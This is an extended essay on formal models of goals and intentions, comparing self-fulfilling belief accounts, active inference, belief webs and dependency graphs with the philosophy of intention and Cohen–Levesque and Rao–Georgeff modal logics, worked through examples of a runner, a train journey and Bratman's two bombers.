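Ngo illustrates this with a race. Suppose Ruth has entered a race next month. Her credence that she will win is 0.36 if she trains and 0.04 if she doesn't, and her credence that she will train is 0.25. Her credence that she will win is therefore 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.12. If she pretends that she has won, her credence that she trained becomes 0.36 × 0.25 / 0.12 = 0.75. If her body then makes her train with that probability, her real chance of winning rises to 0.28.

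The 0.75 depends heavily on her initial credence in training. Winning is nine times as likely with training as without it, so the pretence multiplies the odds of training by nine, from 1 to 3 up to 3 to 1. If she had started at 0.05, the same reasoning would have raised her credence only to 0.32. A second round of the reasoning raises the 0.75 to 0.96, and a third raises it to more than 0.99.

A comment on Ngo's post *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) describes a working version of the idea, the decision transformer. This is a neural network trained on records of games, such as Atari games, to predict what players do. To make it play well, the programmer specifies that the player goes on to win and has the network predict the next move. The network has no utility function and learns nothing while it plays, yet the commenter says it does a decent job with little computation. However, its predictions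 don't separate causation from correlation, it doesn't reliably pick the move most likely to lead to the win, and its choices depend on implicit predictions about how the player will choose later.

The difference between causes and correlations matters for Ruth too. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that her strongest rival will be injured, and that an injury would triple Ruth's chance of winning. If Ruth pretends that she has won, her credence in the injury rises to 25 percent, because a victory would be evidence about the injury as well as about her training. Her training has no effect on whether her rival is injured.

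Modern active inference avoids this by making an honest forecast for each plan, or policy, π. Write Q(o | π) for the agent's forecast of its observations if it follows π, and C(o) for a separate distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes it prefers. The expected free energy of the policy is

G(π) = D(Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)) + ambiguity(π).

The divergence is called risk, and it is large when the forecast is far from the preferences. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would be about the observation, on average, even if it knew the hidden state. For example, fog can make a clock hard to read. The agent then gives each policy a probability proportional to K(π) · exp(−γ · G(π)), where K(π) is the strength of the habit of following π and γ controls how strongly the agent favours better policies.

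For the race, suppose C assigns probability 0.9 to winning. Ruth will learn the result for certain, so the ambiguity is zero. The risk is 0.86 if she trains and 2.05 if she doesn't. With no habit either way, she trains with probability 0.77 when γ = 1 and 0.99 when γ = 4. Her forecast of winning if she trains is still 0.36, whatever C is.

G can also be written as the expected value of −ln C(o) minus the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state. Minimizing the first term maximizes the expected value of ln C(o), so ln C(o) acts as a utility function. Subtracting the second term makes the agent curious, because it lowers G for policies the agent expects to learn from. Active inference theorists regard getting both utility and curiosity from one formula as a main attraction of the theory.

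G doesn't always agree with expected utility. If one plan gave Ruth a 90 percent chance of winning and another 95 percent, the first would match C exactly and have a risk of zero, while the second would have a risk of about 0.02, so she would choose the plan that was less likely to win. She would choose the second plan if C gave winning a probability of 0.999. A modeller therefore has to decide how extreme the preferences should be, and the literature offers little guidance on this. Researchers also don't all use the same definition of expected free energy.

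### What goes wrong in the race

Ngo's objections concern the simpler idea of a credence that the agent fixes too high and then acts to justify. If x is Ruth's credence in winning and her two conditional credences stay put, consistency requires

x = 0.36 · P(train) + 0.04 · (1 − P(train)), so P(train) = (x − 0.04) / 0.32.

Her original x of 0.12 corresponds to a P(train) of 0.25. If she represents her goal by raising x to 0.28, P(train) has to rise to 0.75. Because this credence is self-fulfilling, she becomes more likely to train.

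But a runner who wants to win and has no competing considerations should simply train. Ngo calls the 0.75 an arbitrary product of the initial credence in training. The equation alone doesn't support this, because it gives 0.75 for an x of 0.28 whatever Ruth's starting point. The remark fits planning as inference better, where she reaches the same two numbers by pretending to have won, and a different starting point would have given different numbers. The arbitrary number in the equation is the 0.28, which Ngo says he picked for convenience. An x of 0.2 would have had her train half the time.

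The other fault appears if she aims higher. At an x of 0.36 she must already be certain to train, so no larger x is consistent. An x of 0.5, for example, would require P(train) to be about 1.44, which is impossible. If she keeps x at 0.5 anyway, some other belief has to change. She might decide that training works better than it does or that the other runners are slow, and anything she infers from these beliefs will be wrong too. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* gives a more familiar example. Someone who thinks of himself as successful could apply to a prestigious university, but a rejection would count against that belief. He therefore persuades himself that its courses aren't very interesting and applies somewhere easier, which keeps his belief in his success high although he has done nothing to earn it.

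Active inference already contained a partial answer to both objections. In the calculation with G, a large enough γ makes it as close to certain as we like that Ruth trains. Wishful belief doesn't arise either, because the 0.9 is part of C and Ruth's forecast uses only Q. Ngo grants that the full formalism still confuses him and that he may be missing something. Under this answer, though, C is no longer a belief in the ordinary sense. It has the mathematical form of one, but Ruth doesn't expect to win nine times in ten, and nothing she learns about the race would change C. Keeping her forecasts free of wishful thinking seems to require separating what she expects from what she wants, and a belief-based agent was meant to work without that separation.

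Friston and colleagues move further in this direction in a 2023 active inference paper, quoted in the LessWrong post *refinement of active inference agency ontology*. They note that their field usually supplies rewards to the agent as "privileged" observations, which are precise but sparse. They instead define intended goals over hidden states of the world. Ruth's goal would then be to have won, rather than to see her name at the top of the results, as in the usual approach. This makes the agent's aim clearer, but it doesn't turn the goal back into an expectation.

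Demski considered moving the bias from the beliefs into the actuator. In *FixDT* he imagines a motor that reads the robot's credence, shifts it some way towards the better outcome and acts on the result. If the motor turns on with probability c + 0.1(1 − c) when the robot's credence that it will turn on is c, only a credence of 1 is accurate. The robot's beliefs stay unbiased, and the good action is the only stable one. But the motor now has to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, which takes intelligence in a complicated world. Demski objects that one might as well let such an actuator make the decision, which is classical decision theory again.

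### Graphs whose parts disagree

Ngo wants to keep honest beliefs and wishes in one system, so the system must be able to hold beliefs that conflict. A single probability distribution can't do this. He borrows from probabilistic dependency graphs, a formalism that Oliver Richardson and Joseph Halpern introduced in 2021.

In an ordinary Bayesian network, each variable has a node with exactly one probability table, which gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The tables always combine into a single joint distribution. In a probabilistic dependency graph, each arrow has its own table, and several arrows can point to the same node. One arrow might give a 30 percent chance of rain based on the forecast, and another an 80 percent chance based on the clouds. Each arrow also has a confidence β, which determines the size of the penalty for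 departing from its table.

To measure the conflict, take any single distribution μ over all the variables and compare it with each arrow's table in turn. If an arrow runs from X to Y with table p, then

inconsistency(μ) = Σ β · E[ D(μ(Y | X) ‖ p(Y | X)) ], summed over the arrows,

where E is the average over the values of X, weighted by their probabilities under μ. The graph's overall inconsistency is the smallest value that any μ can achieve, and the μ that achieves it is the best compromise. (Richardson and Halpern add a second term, which only breaks ties when it has little weight.)

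Like these graphs, Ngo's approach tolerates conflicting beliefs, but it doesn't adopt their single score for inconsistency. In *On Goal-Models* he is suspicious of any global measure of inconsistency and would prefer to settle conflicts locally, between neighbouring beliefs. He notes that Richardson's practical algorithm also works locally. Ngo would like a framework he calls a belief web, in which an agent's beliefs are consistent with their neighbours but not necessarily with distant beliefs.

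Ngo also wants concepts to build on one another. When the front half of a cat comes round a corner, a person's concept of a cat constrains what she expects to see next. An arrow in a dependency graph, or a trader in a logical inductor, can represent such a concept by linking several simple beliefs. But arrows can't connect other arrows, whereas people form concepts out of other concepts. No formalism yet does all of this, and Ngo doesn't know what would make a statement true or false when the high-level concepts it uses are themselves only more or less useful.

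### Drives and anchors

In a belief web, a drive pulls the agent's credence in winning upwards. Evidence resists this pull through forces called anchors, which hold credences in place. The web settles where the forces balance, without the agent fixing its credence in winning at any particular value.

In the race example, Ruth's evidence constrains her credence that she will win if she trains and her credence that she will win if she doesn't, because she knows roughly how fast she runs in each case. Ngo argues that evidence doesn't constrain her credence that she will train, because any value would prove accurate. So when a drive pushes up her credence that she will win, the two conditional credences move a little, and her credence that she will train moves as far as it can, perhaps almost to 1.

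Ngo gives no equations for this, but a dependency graph can serve as an illustration. Give it one arrow from training to winning, with Ruth's 0.36 and 0.04 and a confidence of 99. A second arrow, with a confidence of 1, gives winning a probability of 0.9 regardless of anything else, and stands in for the drive. No arrow points to training. The least inconsistent distribution has her train with certainty and gives winning a probability of 0.366. Both faults have nearly gone, since she trains for sure and overestimates her chance by less than one percentage point. If the confidence of the first arrow is only 9, she still trains for sure but puts her chance of winning at 0.43. How far she deceives herself depends on how strong the drive is compared with the anchors. (An arrow has a target and a drive does not, but this makes no difference while the credence is below the target.)

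The cure works only if nothing else in the graph sets a probability for training, which is questionable because Ruth has a record. If she has trained in one month out of four, that is evidence about next month, and Ngo himself lists predictions that old habits will continue among the things that determine what people expect to do. If a third arrow gives training a probability of 0.25, with the same confidence of 99, the least inconsistent distribution has her train with probability 0.253, barely more than her record alone would predict. A drive weak enough not to distort her beliefs about the race is also too weak to change her habits, unless something makes her credence depend less on her record. That might happen if she noticed that her record would stop being a good guide once she expected to train.

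The outcome also depends on how Ruth's body responds to her credence. Ngo assumes that the probability that she trains equals her credence that she will. If she instead trains only when her credence is above one half, a credence of 0.01 leads to no training, the evidence pulls the credence back to 0, and a weak drive never gets her over the threshold. Ngo lists a version of this among his open problems. FixDT compares all the fixed points and jumps to the best one, but a belief web that moves by small adjustments might get stuck in a bad equilibrium. He guesses that the agent could escape by working out the consequences of a hypothetical without letting its current beliefs interfere, and then gradually moving its credences towards the better equilibrium.

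A drive can influence a goal indirectly, by acting on other beliefs. Ngo suspects that human drives come from evolution and act on simple beliefs such as "I will feel pleasure tomorrow" or "I won't be stressed this evening". Their effect spreads through the web of beliefs to statements like "I'll finish my dissertation soon". This last statement is a goal because the student's credence in it is sensitive to drives applied to other beliefs. Drives of any strength affect every connected belief to some extent, so on this account goals and plain beliefs differ only in degree, except in the limit where the drives become vanishingly weak.

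Ngo's February post instead describes goals using goal-models. A goal-model represents how the agent wants the world to be, in the same kind of way that the agent represents how the world is. (*Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* uses the term differently, for expectations that a person can satisfy either by acting or by changing her mind, as the university applicant does.) Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, usually based on simple features such as how much people consume. An architect's goal-model of a cathedral includes details of how its parts should fit together, but she may be unable to score a very different cathedral or say which gamble between two inferior ones she would accept.

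The comparison between what is and what is wanted then guides action directly. A rocket fixed on a target corrects its course when it drifts, without calculating how bad it would be to miss on each side. This works best near the goal. A student who hopes to run a large company has no course to correct yet and must first choose between quite different plans, which looks more like the standard model. Ngo suggests that even this choice serves to keep something on course, namely the student's idea of who he is. Belief webs still steer towards the wanted world, but they don't represent it separately.

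### Likely, and up to the agent

The logical-induction sequence defines a goal as a belief that, according to the agent's model, is both probable and conditional on the agent's actions. *Two Paths from Logical Induction: Part 0* credits this definition to *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a post from July. The definition needs neither a separate distribution nor a force. "I will be hydrated" is a goal because the speaker expects it and it requires drinking. "The sun will rise" is not a goal because, although probable, it doesn't depend on anything the speaker does. "I will freeze" does depend on the speaker's actions, but it is not a goal because the speaker thinks it unlikely.

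The idea appears in two posts older than the July post, neither of which has a formula. *An informal definition of goals for embedded agents* defines an agent's goals as the events in her model of herself that are likely, but only if she acts to bring them about. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* has a version closer to active inference, in which goals are strong prior expectations about experience that depend on the agent doing something.

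One way to make the definition exact is to say that g is a goal if P(g) is high and there is an action a such that P(g | a) is much greater than P(g | not a). The comparison is necessary because requiring only that P(a | g) be high would count too many things as goals. If Ruth is 98 percent sure that she will drink some water today, she is also 98 percent sure of it given that the sun rises, so the sunrise would count as her goal. The September post might suggest this test when it explains that an observer who knows the goal can guess that the agent will believe the action into existence.

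As in the standard model, the comparison requires dividing by zero, here whenever Ruth is certain that she will train. Taken literally, the definition therefore implies that a perfectly decisive agent has no goals. An agent avoids this problem if it always keeps a little doubt about what it will do, or if it knows how the world would respond to each credence it might adopt, as an agent in FixDT does.

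This definition has an advantage over active inference because it doesn't require the agent to be more confident than the evidence supports. A goal is something that the agent expects to happen and would be right to expect. But the definition only identifies goals once the agent's expectations about its actions have settled. If Ruth has come to expect that she will stay in bed, then being well rested at noon is likely and depends on her staying there, so it becomes her goal. The definition correctly describes both this Sunday and the one with lunch, but it gives no reason why she should have the one with lunch. Vazquez Nuñez looks for that reason in inductive biases, a reasoner's built-in tendencies to favour some hypotheses over others.

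### Sore legs, a relapse and a long shot

Three cases show how the definitions differ. Ruth expects training to make her legs sore, and she doesn't want sore legs. Owen, who stopped drinking a year ago, expects with dread that he will drink at a wedding on Saturday. Ruth also trains in order to win, though she thinks she will probably lose. In ordinary speech, winning is a goal, but having sore legs and drinking at the wedding are not.

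| Definition of a goal | Sore legs | Owen's relapse | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence held artificially high | Not a goal | Not a goal | A goal, with an inflated credence |
| Outcome favoured by the preference distribution C | Not a goal | Not a goal | A goal |
| Likely, and dependent on action beliefs | A goal | A goal | Not a goal |
| Credence sensitive to drives | A goal | Depends on the drive | A goal |

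The definition by likelihood gets all three wrong. Suppose Ruth is 95 percent sure that she will train, and that her credence in sore legs is 0.9 if she trains and 0.05 if she doesn't. Her overall credence in sore legs is 0.86 and depends almost entirely on her training, so by this definition sore legs are a goal. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* argues in a footnote that someone who is sure she will get hungry if she doesn't eat does not have hunger as a goal, because being sure of the "if" is not the same as expecting the hunger. This answer works as long as she plans to eat. If she is fasting for a religious holiday, she does expect to be hungry as a result of what she expects to do, so by this definition hunger is her goal.

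Adjusting the numbers won't help. A second runner might want sore legs, perhaps because they make her feel that she has worked, and not care about the race. She could have the same credences as Ruth about training, soreness and winning. A definition based only on an agent's present credences would then have to give both runners the same goals.

In active inference, they differ either because they have different C or because only one of them has a higher credence in soreness than the evidence supports. The modeller supplies this difference, so the distinction is less of an achievement than it looks.

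Belief webs handle this case poorly. A drive that raises Ruth's credence in winning also raises her credence in training, and with it her credence in sore legs. The sensitivity test therefore counts sore legs as a goal just as much as finishing the dissertation, since in both cases the drive acts on some other belief. But finishing the dissertation helps bring about the pleasure that the drive acts on, while sore legs don't help Ruth win. A repaired definition could require a goal to contribute to whatever the drive acts on. The web would need to represent causes as well as correlations, because unusually sore legs may be a sign of unusually hard training, and so could predict winning even among runners who train.

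Owen's case is harder for every account, because his drinking is an action and his expectation of it may be self-fulfilling. If predictions cause actions, a dreaded prediction does so just as a welcome one does. The full version of active inference handles this with the habit term K. Suppose Owen's habits favour drinking by 19 to 1, while the expected free energy of staying sober is lower by 2. With γ = 1, the odds that he drinks are 19 · exp(−2), or about 2.6 to 1, so he expects to drink with a probability of 0.72 even though C favours sobriety. In this model, habit causes his relapse, which seems right.

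In a belief web, Owen's wish to stay sober lowers his credence that he will drink, and his craving raises it. Whether the relapse is a goal then depends on which drive one varies. Ngo would probably accept this, since he sees the self-predictive model's ability to make sense of internal conflict as an advantage. His example is a former alcoholic who celebrates each milestone of sobriety and builds his life story around being sober. The man's belief that he is sober also affects what he expects to do, and serves as a commitment against drinking.

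Vazquez Nuñez could accept the conclusion that the relapse is one of Owen's goals. The September post treats preferences as an abstraction for predicting actions, and says that on this view the only preferences are those revealed by behaviour. Owen's dread would show up as well-funded traders in his head who bet against the drink and might eventually win. This is a reasonable way to predict what Owen will do on Saturday night. It is less useful to Owen, who wants to know how to keep his goal of staying sober, because it implies that he doesn't currently have that goal.

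The July post concedes only one failure, which is that the definition excludes long shots such as winning an Olympic medal. If Ruth is certain to train, her credence in winning is 0.36, so winning is too unlikely to count as a goal. Lowering the threshold would include winning, but it would also include many other improbable results of training, such as being hit by a car, which is more likely if Ruth goes running. One could say instead that her real goal is to be as fit as possible on the day, which is both likely and up to her. But she wants to be fit because she wants to win, so the definition would leave out the reason for everything else she does.

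The post suggests an inductive bias in favour of "I will win an Olympic medal", strong enough that beliefs about diet and exercise adjust to fit it rather than the reverse. This resembles the artificially high credence of active inference and could have the same faults. An athlete with such a bias might train, or she might come to believe that the competition is weak. Ngo's drives account better for unlikely goals, because a belief can be sensitive to drives without having a high credence. Ruth's credence in winning rises from 0.12 to about 0.36 as the drive takes effect, and the belief counts as a goal throughout.

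Another repair still uses only beliefs but looks at how they change. It counts a statement as a goal when losing one way of making it true raises the agent's credence that she will use another. When the railway cancels Ruth's train, her credence that she will take a bus goes up, and when her running club closes, so does her credence that she will run alone. Winning passes this test whatever her credence in it. Sore legs fail, because learning that new shoes will prevent them doesn't make her more likely to run in the old ones. Owen's relapse fails if he is relieved to hear that the wedding will have no alcohol, and passes if the news makes him more likely to stop at a bar on the way. Bratman used a similar test to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. Something must still explain why Ruth's credences change as they do, perhaps a drive, a bias or a preference, and the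 test can't be applied to an agent at a single moment.

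## Intentions and persistent goals in modal logic

The test that separates winning from sore legs is whether Ruth looks for another means when one fails. It comes from the philosophy of intention, where philosophers have long disagreed about whether intending to do something is a way of believing that one will do it. Since 1990 logicians have built formal systems based on the competing answers. The best known defines a persistent goal partly by what the agent believes over time.

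### Does intending include believing?

Near the start of *Intention*, Anscombe compares "I am going to be sick" with "I am going to take a walk". Both are statements about the speaker's future that can turn out false. The speaker usually has evidence that she will be sick, such as nausea, whereas she has a reason for taking a walk, such as wanting some air. Velleman went further and concluded that an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation.

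This belief theory explains why Ruth can tell her mother "I'll be on the 9:10" as soon as she has decided. It also explains why it would be irrational for her to intend both to catch the 9:10 and to stay in bed until ten. Her beliefs would contradict each other, so the theory needs no separate rule that intentions must be consistent.

Paul Grice raised the standard objection in "Intention and Uncertainty" (1971). Before Ruth decides, she has no good evidence that she will catch the train rather than stay in bed. Once she decides, she is confident of catching it, though she has observed nothing new. If her wish for the lunch produced the belief, the belief looks like wishful thinking. Grice's solution was to treat willing as a separate state from belief. Ruth wills that she catch the train, and she believes that she will catch it because she has willed it. Her belief then rests on ordinary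 evidence.

Velleman replies that Ruth's belief would be self-fulfilling. We ask people to have evidence because a belief without it may well be false, but Ruth runs no such risk if she knows that her body will act on whichever belief she forms.

Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, finds a gap in this, because knowing that she will be right either way gives Ruth no reason to believe that she will go rather than that she won't. Some philosophers fill the gap by letting her believe whatever it would be useful to believe, but Antill thinks this confuses two kinds of reason. If a neighbour offered Ruth £50 just for believing that she will catch the train, the money would be a benefit of having the belief, whereas her mother's delight at seeing her would be a benefit of the belief being true. He calls reasons like the £50 pragmatic and reasons like the delight optimistic.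 He argues that optimistic reasons can support the truth of a self-fulfilling belief, because a person who relies on them is deciding what will happen. Ruth should therefore believe whatever would be best if it were true.

This answers Grice, but it doesn't build intention from beliefs alone, because Antill's rule, like FixDT, needs a standard of what is best before the agent can form the belief.

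Bratman objected to the belief theory on different grounds, arguing that people can intend to do things they don't expect to do. In one of his examples, a man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to stop paying attention and ride past. If he thought about it, he would have no opinion on whether he will stop. In a similar example from Davidson, a man presses hard on his pen, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, without believing that he is succeeding. Bratman concluded that there is an asymmetry, in that it is irrational to intend to stop at the shop while believing that one won't, but not irrational to intend it without believing that one will.

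A belief theorist can say that the cyclist intends only to try, or that he hasn't made up his mind. That seems strained if he has already picked a route that passes the shop. But a weaker belief theory could still be true, one in which intending requires only some credence in success. The case would then show that this credence can be well below 1.

### Intentions as parts of plans

Bratman's account starts from the limits of human thinking. According to *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), he argues that agents need plans because they lack the time to work out the best course of action at every moment, and because they have to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. Agents with these limits do better to decide some things in advance and keep to those decisions.

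Bratman thinks an intention is more than a strong desire. He calls desires potential influencers of conduct and intentions controllers of it. In an example of his that Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) quote, a person who desires to play basketball this afternoon still has to weigh that desire against his others, but once he intends to play, he can stop weighing them.

Plans are usually incomplete. In October Ruth might intend to visit her mother in the spring without having chosen a weekend. Later she picks one, then chooses the train over the car, then the 9:10 over the 9:25. Each choice raises a new question about means and makes other questions pointless. Once she intends to go by train, she has no reason to check the traffic.

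Existing intentions also rule out some, but not all, options that conflict with them. Suppose Ruth believes that she will be at home at ten to take in a parcel. Being on the train at ten is incompatible with that belief, but the option is admissible because she would stop believing that she will be at home if she decided to take the train. It would be inadmissible if it conflicted with a belief that her decision couldn't change, such as the belief that the line is closed.

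According to Meyer and colleagues' summary, an agent abandons an intention only if she has achieved it, believes she cannot achieve it, or abandons another intention that it served. Cohen and Levesque built their definitions around these conditions.

### Timelines, belief and choice

In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque set out to make explicit when an agent can drop a goal. Their logic has no basic symbol for intention, which they define using belief, choice, action and time. Meyer and colleagues find this surprising in a formal version of Bratman's theory, because Bratman had argued that intention can't be reduced to other attitudes.

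*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel 2005), a master's thesis, sets out the system in detail. A possible world is a timeline with no branches and one event for each whole number, so it includes everything Ruth ever does. HAPPENS(a) is true at a point on a timeline if the action a comes next, and DONE(a) is true if a has just finished. LATER(p) is true if p is false now but true at some later point.

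BEL(p) means that p is true on every timeline the agent considers possible, and GOAL(p) means that p is true on every timeline the agent has chosen. A condition called realism requires every chosen timeline to be one the agent considers possible.

Suppose that on Saturday night Ruth considers four timelines possible. On the first, she takes the 9:10 train and has lunch with her mother at noon. On the second, she takes the same train, but it is delayed and they have lunch at one. On the third, she drives and they have lunch at noon. On the fourth, she stays in bed and doesn't have lunch with her mother. If she chooses the two timelines with the train, taking the 9:10 and having lunch with her mother are both goals, because they happen on both timelines. Having lunch at noon is not a goal, because it happens on only one of them.

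She could instead have chosen only the timeline on which the train is on time. Lunch at noon would then be a goal even if she thought a delay much more likely, because realism requires only that she consider the chosen timelines possible. Unlike the definition of a goal as something likely, this system therefore allows unlikely goals. Ruth can have winning her race as a goal by choosing only the timelines on which she wins.

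If intending is believing, as the belief theory holds, then once Ruth decides to take the train, she no longer considers the timelines with the car and the bed possible. On Cohen and Levesque's account, those timelines are no longer among the ones she has chosen, but she can still consider them possible. Bratman's cyclist, for example, has chosen timelines on which he stops at the bookshop but still considers timelines on which he rides past possible.

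Realism has the awkward consequence that whatever Ruth believes to be inevitable is one of her goals. If p is true on every timeline she considers possible, it is also true on every timeline she has chosen, since those are among them. So BEL(p) implies GOAL(p). She is certain that the sun will rise on Sunday, so its rising is one of her goals. The same holds for outcomes an agent would rather avoid. As long as Owen merely expects to drink at the wedding, he can choose timelines on which he stays sober. If he becomes certain that he will drink, no sober timeline is left to choose, and drinking becomes one of his goals.

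The usual defence is that GOAL describes what the futures the agent has settled for have in common, which must include whatever she can't avoid, rather than what attracts her. Later writers have renamed the operator to avoid this misunderstanding, with Meyer and colleagues calling it preference and others calling it choice. Meyer and colleagues also report a weaker form of realism, due to David Sadek, under which the chosen timelines need only overlap with the ones the agent considers possible. BEL(p) then rules out GOAL(¬p) but no longer implies GOAL(p), so the sunrise needn't be a goal. The drawback is that Ruth may believe some of the timelines she has chosen can't happen.

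### What makes a goal persistent

A persistent goal has three parts. In the version that Creel reproduces, an agent has p as a persistent goal if

BEL(¬p), and GOAL(LATER(p)), and the agent will not stop having GOAL(LATER(p)) before either BEL(p) or BEL(p will never be true).

If p is "Ruth has boarded the 9:10", BEL(¬p) holds on Saturday night because she knows she hasn't boarded it yet. This condition excludes goals of keeping things as they are, such as staying healthy. GOAL(LATER(p)) holds because she boards it on both of the timelines she has chosen. The remaining condition commits her to keeping the goal until she believes that she has boarded or that she never will.

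Whether Ruth meets that last condition depends on what she does on Sunday. If she gives up at six in the morning while still thinking she might go, she didn't have a persistent goal on Saturday night, however determined she felt. Creel points out that an agent may not know whether it meets the condition, so it can be wrong about its own commitments. An observer on Saturday couldn't find out either, even with a complete description of her beliefs and choices at the time.

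Cohen and Levesque called an agent fanatically committed if it can drop its goal under no other conditions. Because most commitments serve some further purpose, Cohen and Levesque also defined a persistent goal relative to a reason q. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) defines this almost the same way as the fanatical version, except that the agent may also drop the goal if it comes to believe that q is false. Often q is the statement that the agent has some higher goal. A plan is then a chain of persistent goals, each relative to the one above it.

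On Saturday evening Ruth adopts the goal of having lunch at her mother's, relative to her mother's being well enough to cook. She then adopts the goal of boarding the 9:10 train, relative to her having the lunch goal. On Sunday she wakes to heavy rain and would rather stay in bed, but the rain affects neither reason and doesn't make either goal impossible, so she keeps both. At eight the railway cancels the 9:10. She now believes she will never board it, so she drops that goal. She keeps the lunch goal because she thinks there are buses, and she adopts the goal of catching one, relative to the lunch goal. At noon she sits down to lunch, believes she has achieved the lunch goal, and drops it.

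If her mother had telephoned at eight to say she was ill, Ruth would have dropped the lunch goal because the reason for it no longer held. She could still have boarded the train, but her reason for boarding it was the lunch goal, which she no longer had. Meyer and colleagues describe a student who is locked out of his building at night and plans to climb the wall. When another student comes home and opens the door, the first student drops his plan, although he has neither climbed the wall nor found it unclimbable. They also observe that the general condition q makes it hard to say anything beyond specific cases. If q can be "Ruth still feels like going", the commitment is very weak.

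The dropping rule also causes problems when people act together. Levesque and colleagues describe two drivers, one of whom leads until the other knows the way home. If the leader privately realises that he doesn't know where the other lives, he has to give up the goal and may speed off without telling the other driver. They therefore define a joint persistent goal, under which someone who discovers that the shared goal is achieved or impossible acquires the goal of making this known to the other. Unlike the individual definition, this explains why team members who share a plan keep talking to each other.

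### From persistent goals to intentions

Someone can have a persistent goal without doing anything about it, or can achieve it by accident. Roderick Chisholm described a nephew who wants to kill his uncle for the inheritance. The nephew drives towards his uncle's house in such agitation that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He gets what he wanted, but he doesn't kill his uncle intentionally.

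Cohen and Levesque handle this by making the agent's state of mind part of the goal. Their definition of intending an action a is

INTEND(a) = P-GOAL( DONE( BEL(HAPPENS(a))? ; a ) ),

where P-GOAL stands for a persistent goal, the question mark means that the condition before it holds at that moment, and the semicolon means "followed by". To intend to board the train is to have the persistent goal of having boarded it straight after believing that one was about to. If Ruth sleepwalks onto the 9:10, she has boarded it but hasn't fulfilled her intention. Levesque and colleagues strengthen this so that the agent must believe throughout that she is doing the action.

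To intend an outcome, such as the uncle's death, is to have a persistent goal of having caused it through some sequence of events. Just before those events, the agent must have believed that something she was about to do would cause the outcome, and her chosen timelines must not have excluded the way it actually happened. The nephew doesn't meet the belief requirement, because he doesn't believe as he speeds along that he is about to kill anybody.

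Intention therefore involves belief in two ways. The agent must aim to do the thing knowingly, as Anscombe thought people do when they act intentionally, and under realism she can't intend what she believes won't happen. She needn't believe in advance that she will succeed, so Bratman's asymmetry still holds.

It is lost in Meyer and colleagues' simplified definition, where an agent intends p if p is a persistent goal and she believes that at some later time she does something after which p is true. They describe this as believing that she can achieve p by her own action. But a timeline without branches contains only what happens, so a belief about what she does on every timeline she considers possible is a belief about what she will do. The absent-minded cyclist therefore doesn't intend to stop at the bookshop under this definition.

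### Will not and cannot

The lack of branches also weakens persistence. Cohen and Levesque's condition for giving up requires only a belief that p will never be true, although it is usually described as believing that the goal is impossible. An agent who changes her mind can therefore meet it without discovering any obstacle. Suppose that at six on Sunday morning Ruth comes to believe that she will stay in bed. She knows that she could still catch the 9:10, but she doesn't board it on any timeline she now considers possible, so she meets the condition for dropping the goal. Realism even obliges her to drop it, because she has no timeline left on which she boards.

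If an agent's decisions are separate from its beliefs, one can perhaps reply that Ruth decided to stay in bed while she was still uncertain, so she gave up too early and broke her commitment. A belief-based agent makes no separate decision. It changes its mind by forming a new belief about what it will do, so any reversal it is certain of meets the condition immediately. The condition therefore constrains such an agent only when it gives up a goal while still unsure what it will do, which matters for any attempt to define values as persistent goals.

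*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) presents a logic of belief, desire and intention (BDI) that distinguishes what an agent won't do from what it can't do. Each possible world is a tree with one past and many futures. The branches within a tree are the choices open to the agent, and different trees represent what it doesn't know about the world. A statement is optional if it is true on at least one path from the present and inevitable if it is true on all of them. At six in the morning, every tree that Ruth considers possible still has a path on which she catches the train, whatever she expects to do.

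They also treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal, as Bratman wanted, and use separate axioms to describe how long an intention lasts, each of which gives a different kind of agent.

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | The railway cancels the train | Ruth stops wanting the lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | she believes she has achieved it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
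| Single-minded | she believes that, or no longer believes it is an option | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | she believes she has achieved it, or it is no longer one of her goals | Drops it | Drops it |

The open-minded agent drops the cancelled train because goals in this logic must be things the agent believes she can achieve. Rao and Georgeff also describe mixed agents, and they find one kind especially interesting: an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It can change what it aims for, but it doesn't reconsider its method once it has committed to one.

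Of the three kinds of commitment, blind commitment gives the most stable intentions, but it has absurd results. Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and a blindly committed agent can drop one only when she believes she has achieved it. So an agent who intends to catch a train will eventually believe she has caught it, even if the railway has closed the line. If her beliefs are always true, she will actually catch it. Rao and Georgeff concede that such theorems are less useful than one would like, because they hold whether or not the agent ever acts on the intention.

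They do prove a better theorem for single-minded agents. If Ruth does only what she intends to do, and keeps her beliefs about what her actions will lead to while she carries them out, she will come to believe that she has achieved her aim. If her beliefs are also true, she will have achieved it. The theorem shows that the axioms fit together sensibly, but because it assumes a world without surprises, it gives little idea of how Ruth would cope with one, such as a strike.

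### Two bombers

Bratman devised two cases to show that people don't intend everything they expect to cause. Terror Bomber aims to break the enemy's morale by killing children in a school. Strategic Bomber aims to destroy a munitions factory next to the school. Both are certain that their bombs will kill the children, and both go ahead, but only Terror Bomber intends the deaths.

Bratman distinguishes the two bombers by the rest of their planning. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, perhaps by finding out when they will be in school. If he is also considering a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the school, his intention rules it out. If the children move to another building, he changes his target. Strategic Bomber does none of this. He might order the troop movement anyway, since an evacuation would not affect his plan. Ruth's attitude to her sore legs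 is like Strategic Bomber's attitude to the children's deaths.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, GOAL doesn't distinguish between the bombers. If an agent chooses p and believes that p implies q, then q is true on every chosen timeline, so q is also a goal. The children die on every timeline that Strategic Bomber has chosen, so their deaths are one of his goals. In the race example, Ruth avoids having sore legs as a goal only because she isn't certain that training will cause them. Her credence is 0.9, so she can choose timelines on which she trains and feels fine.

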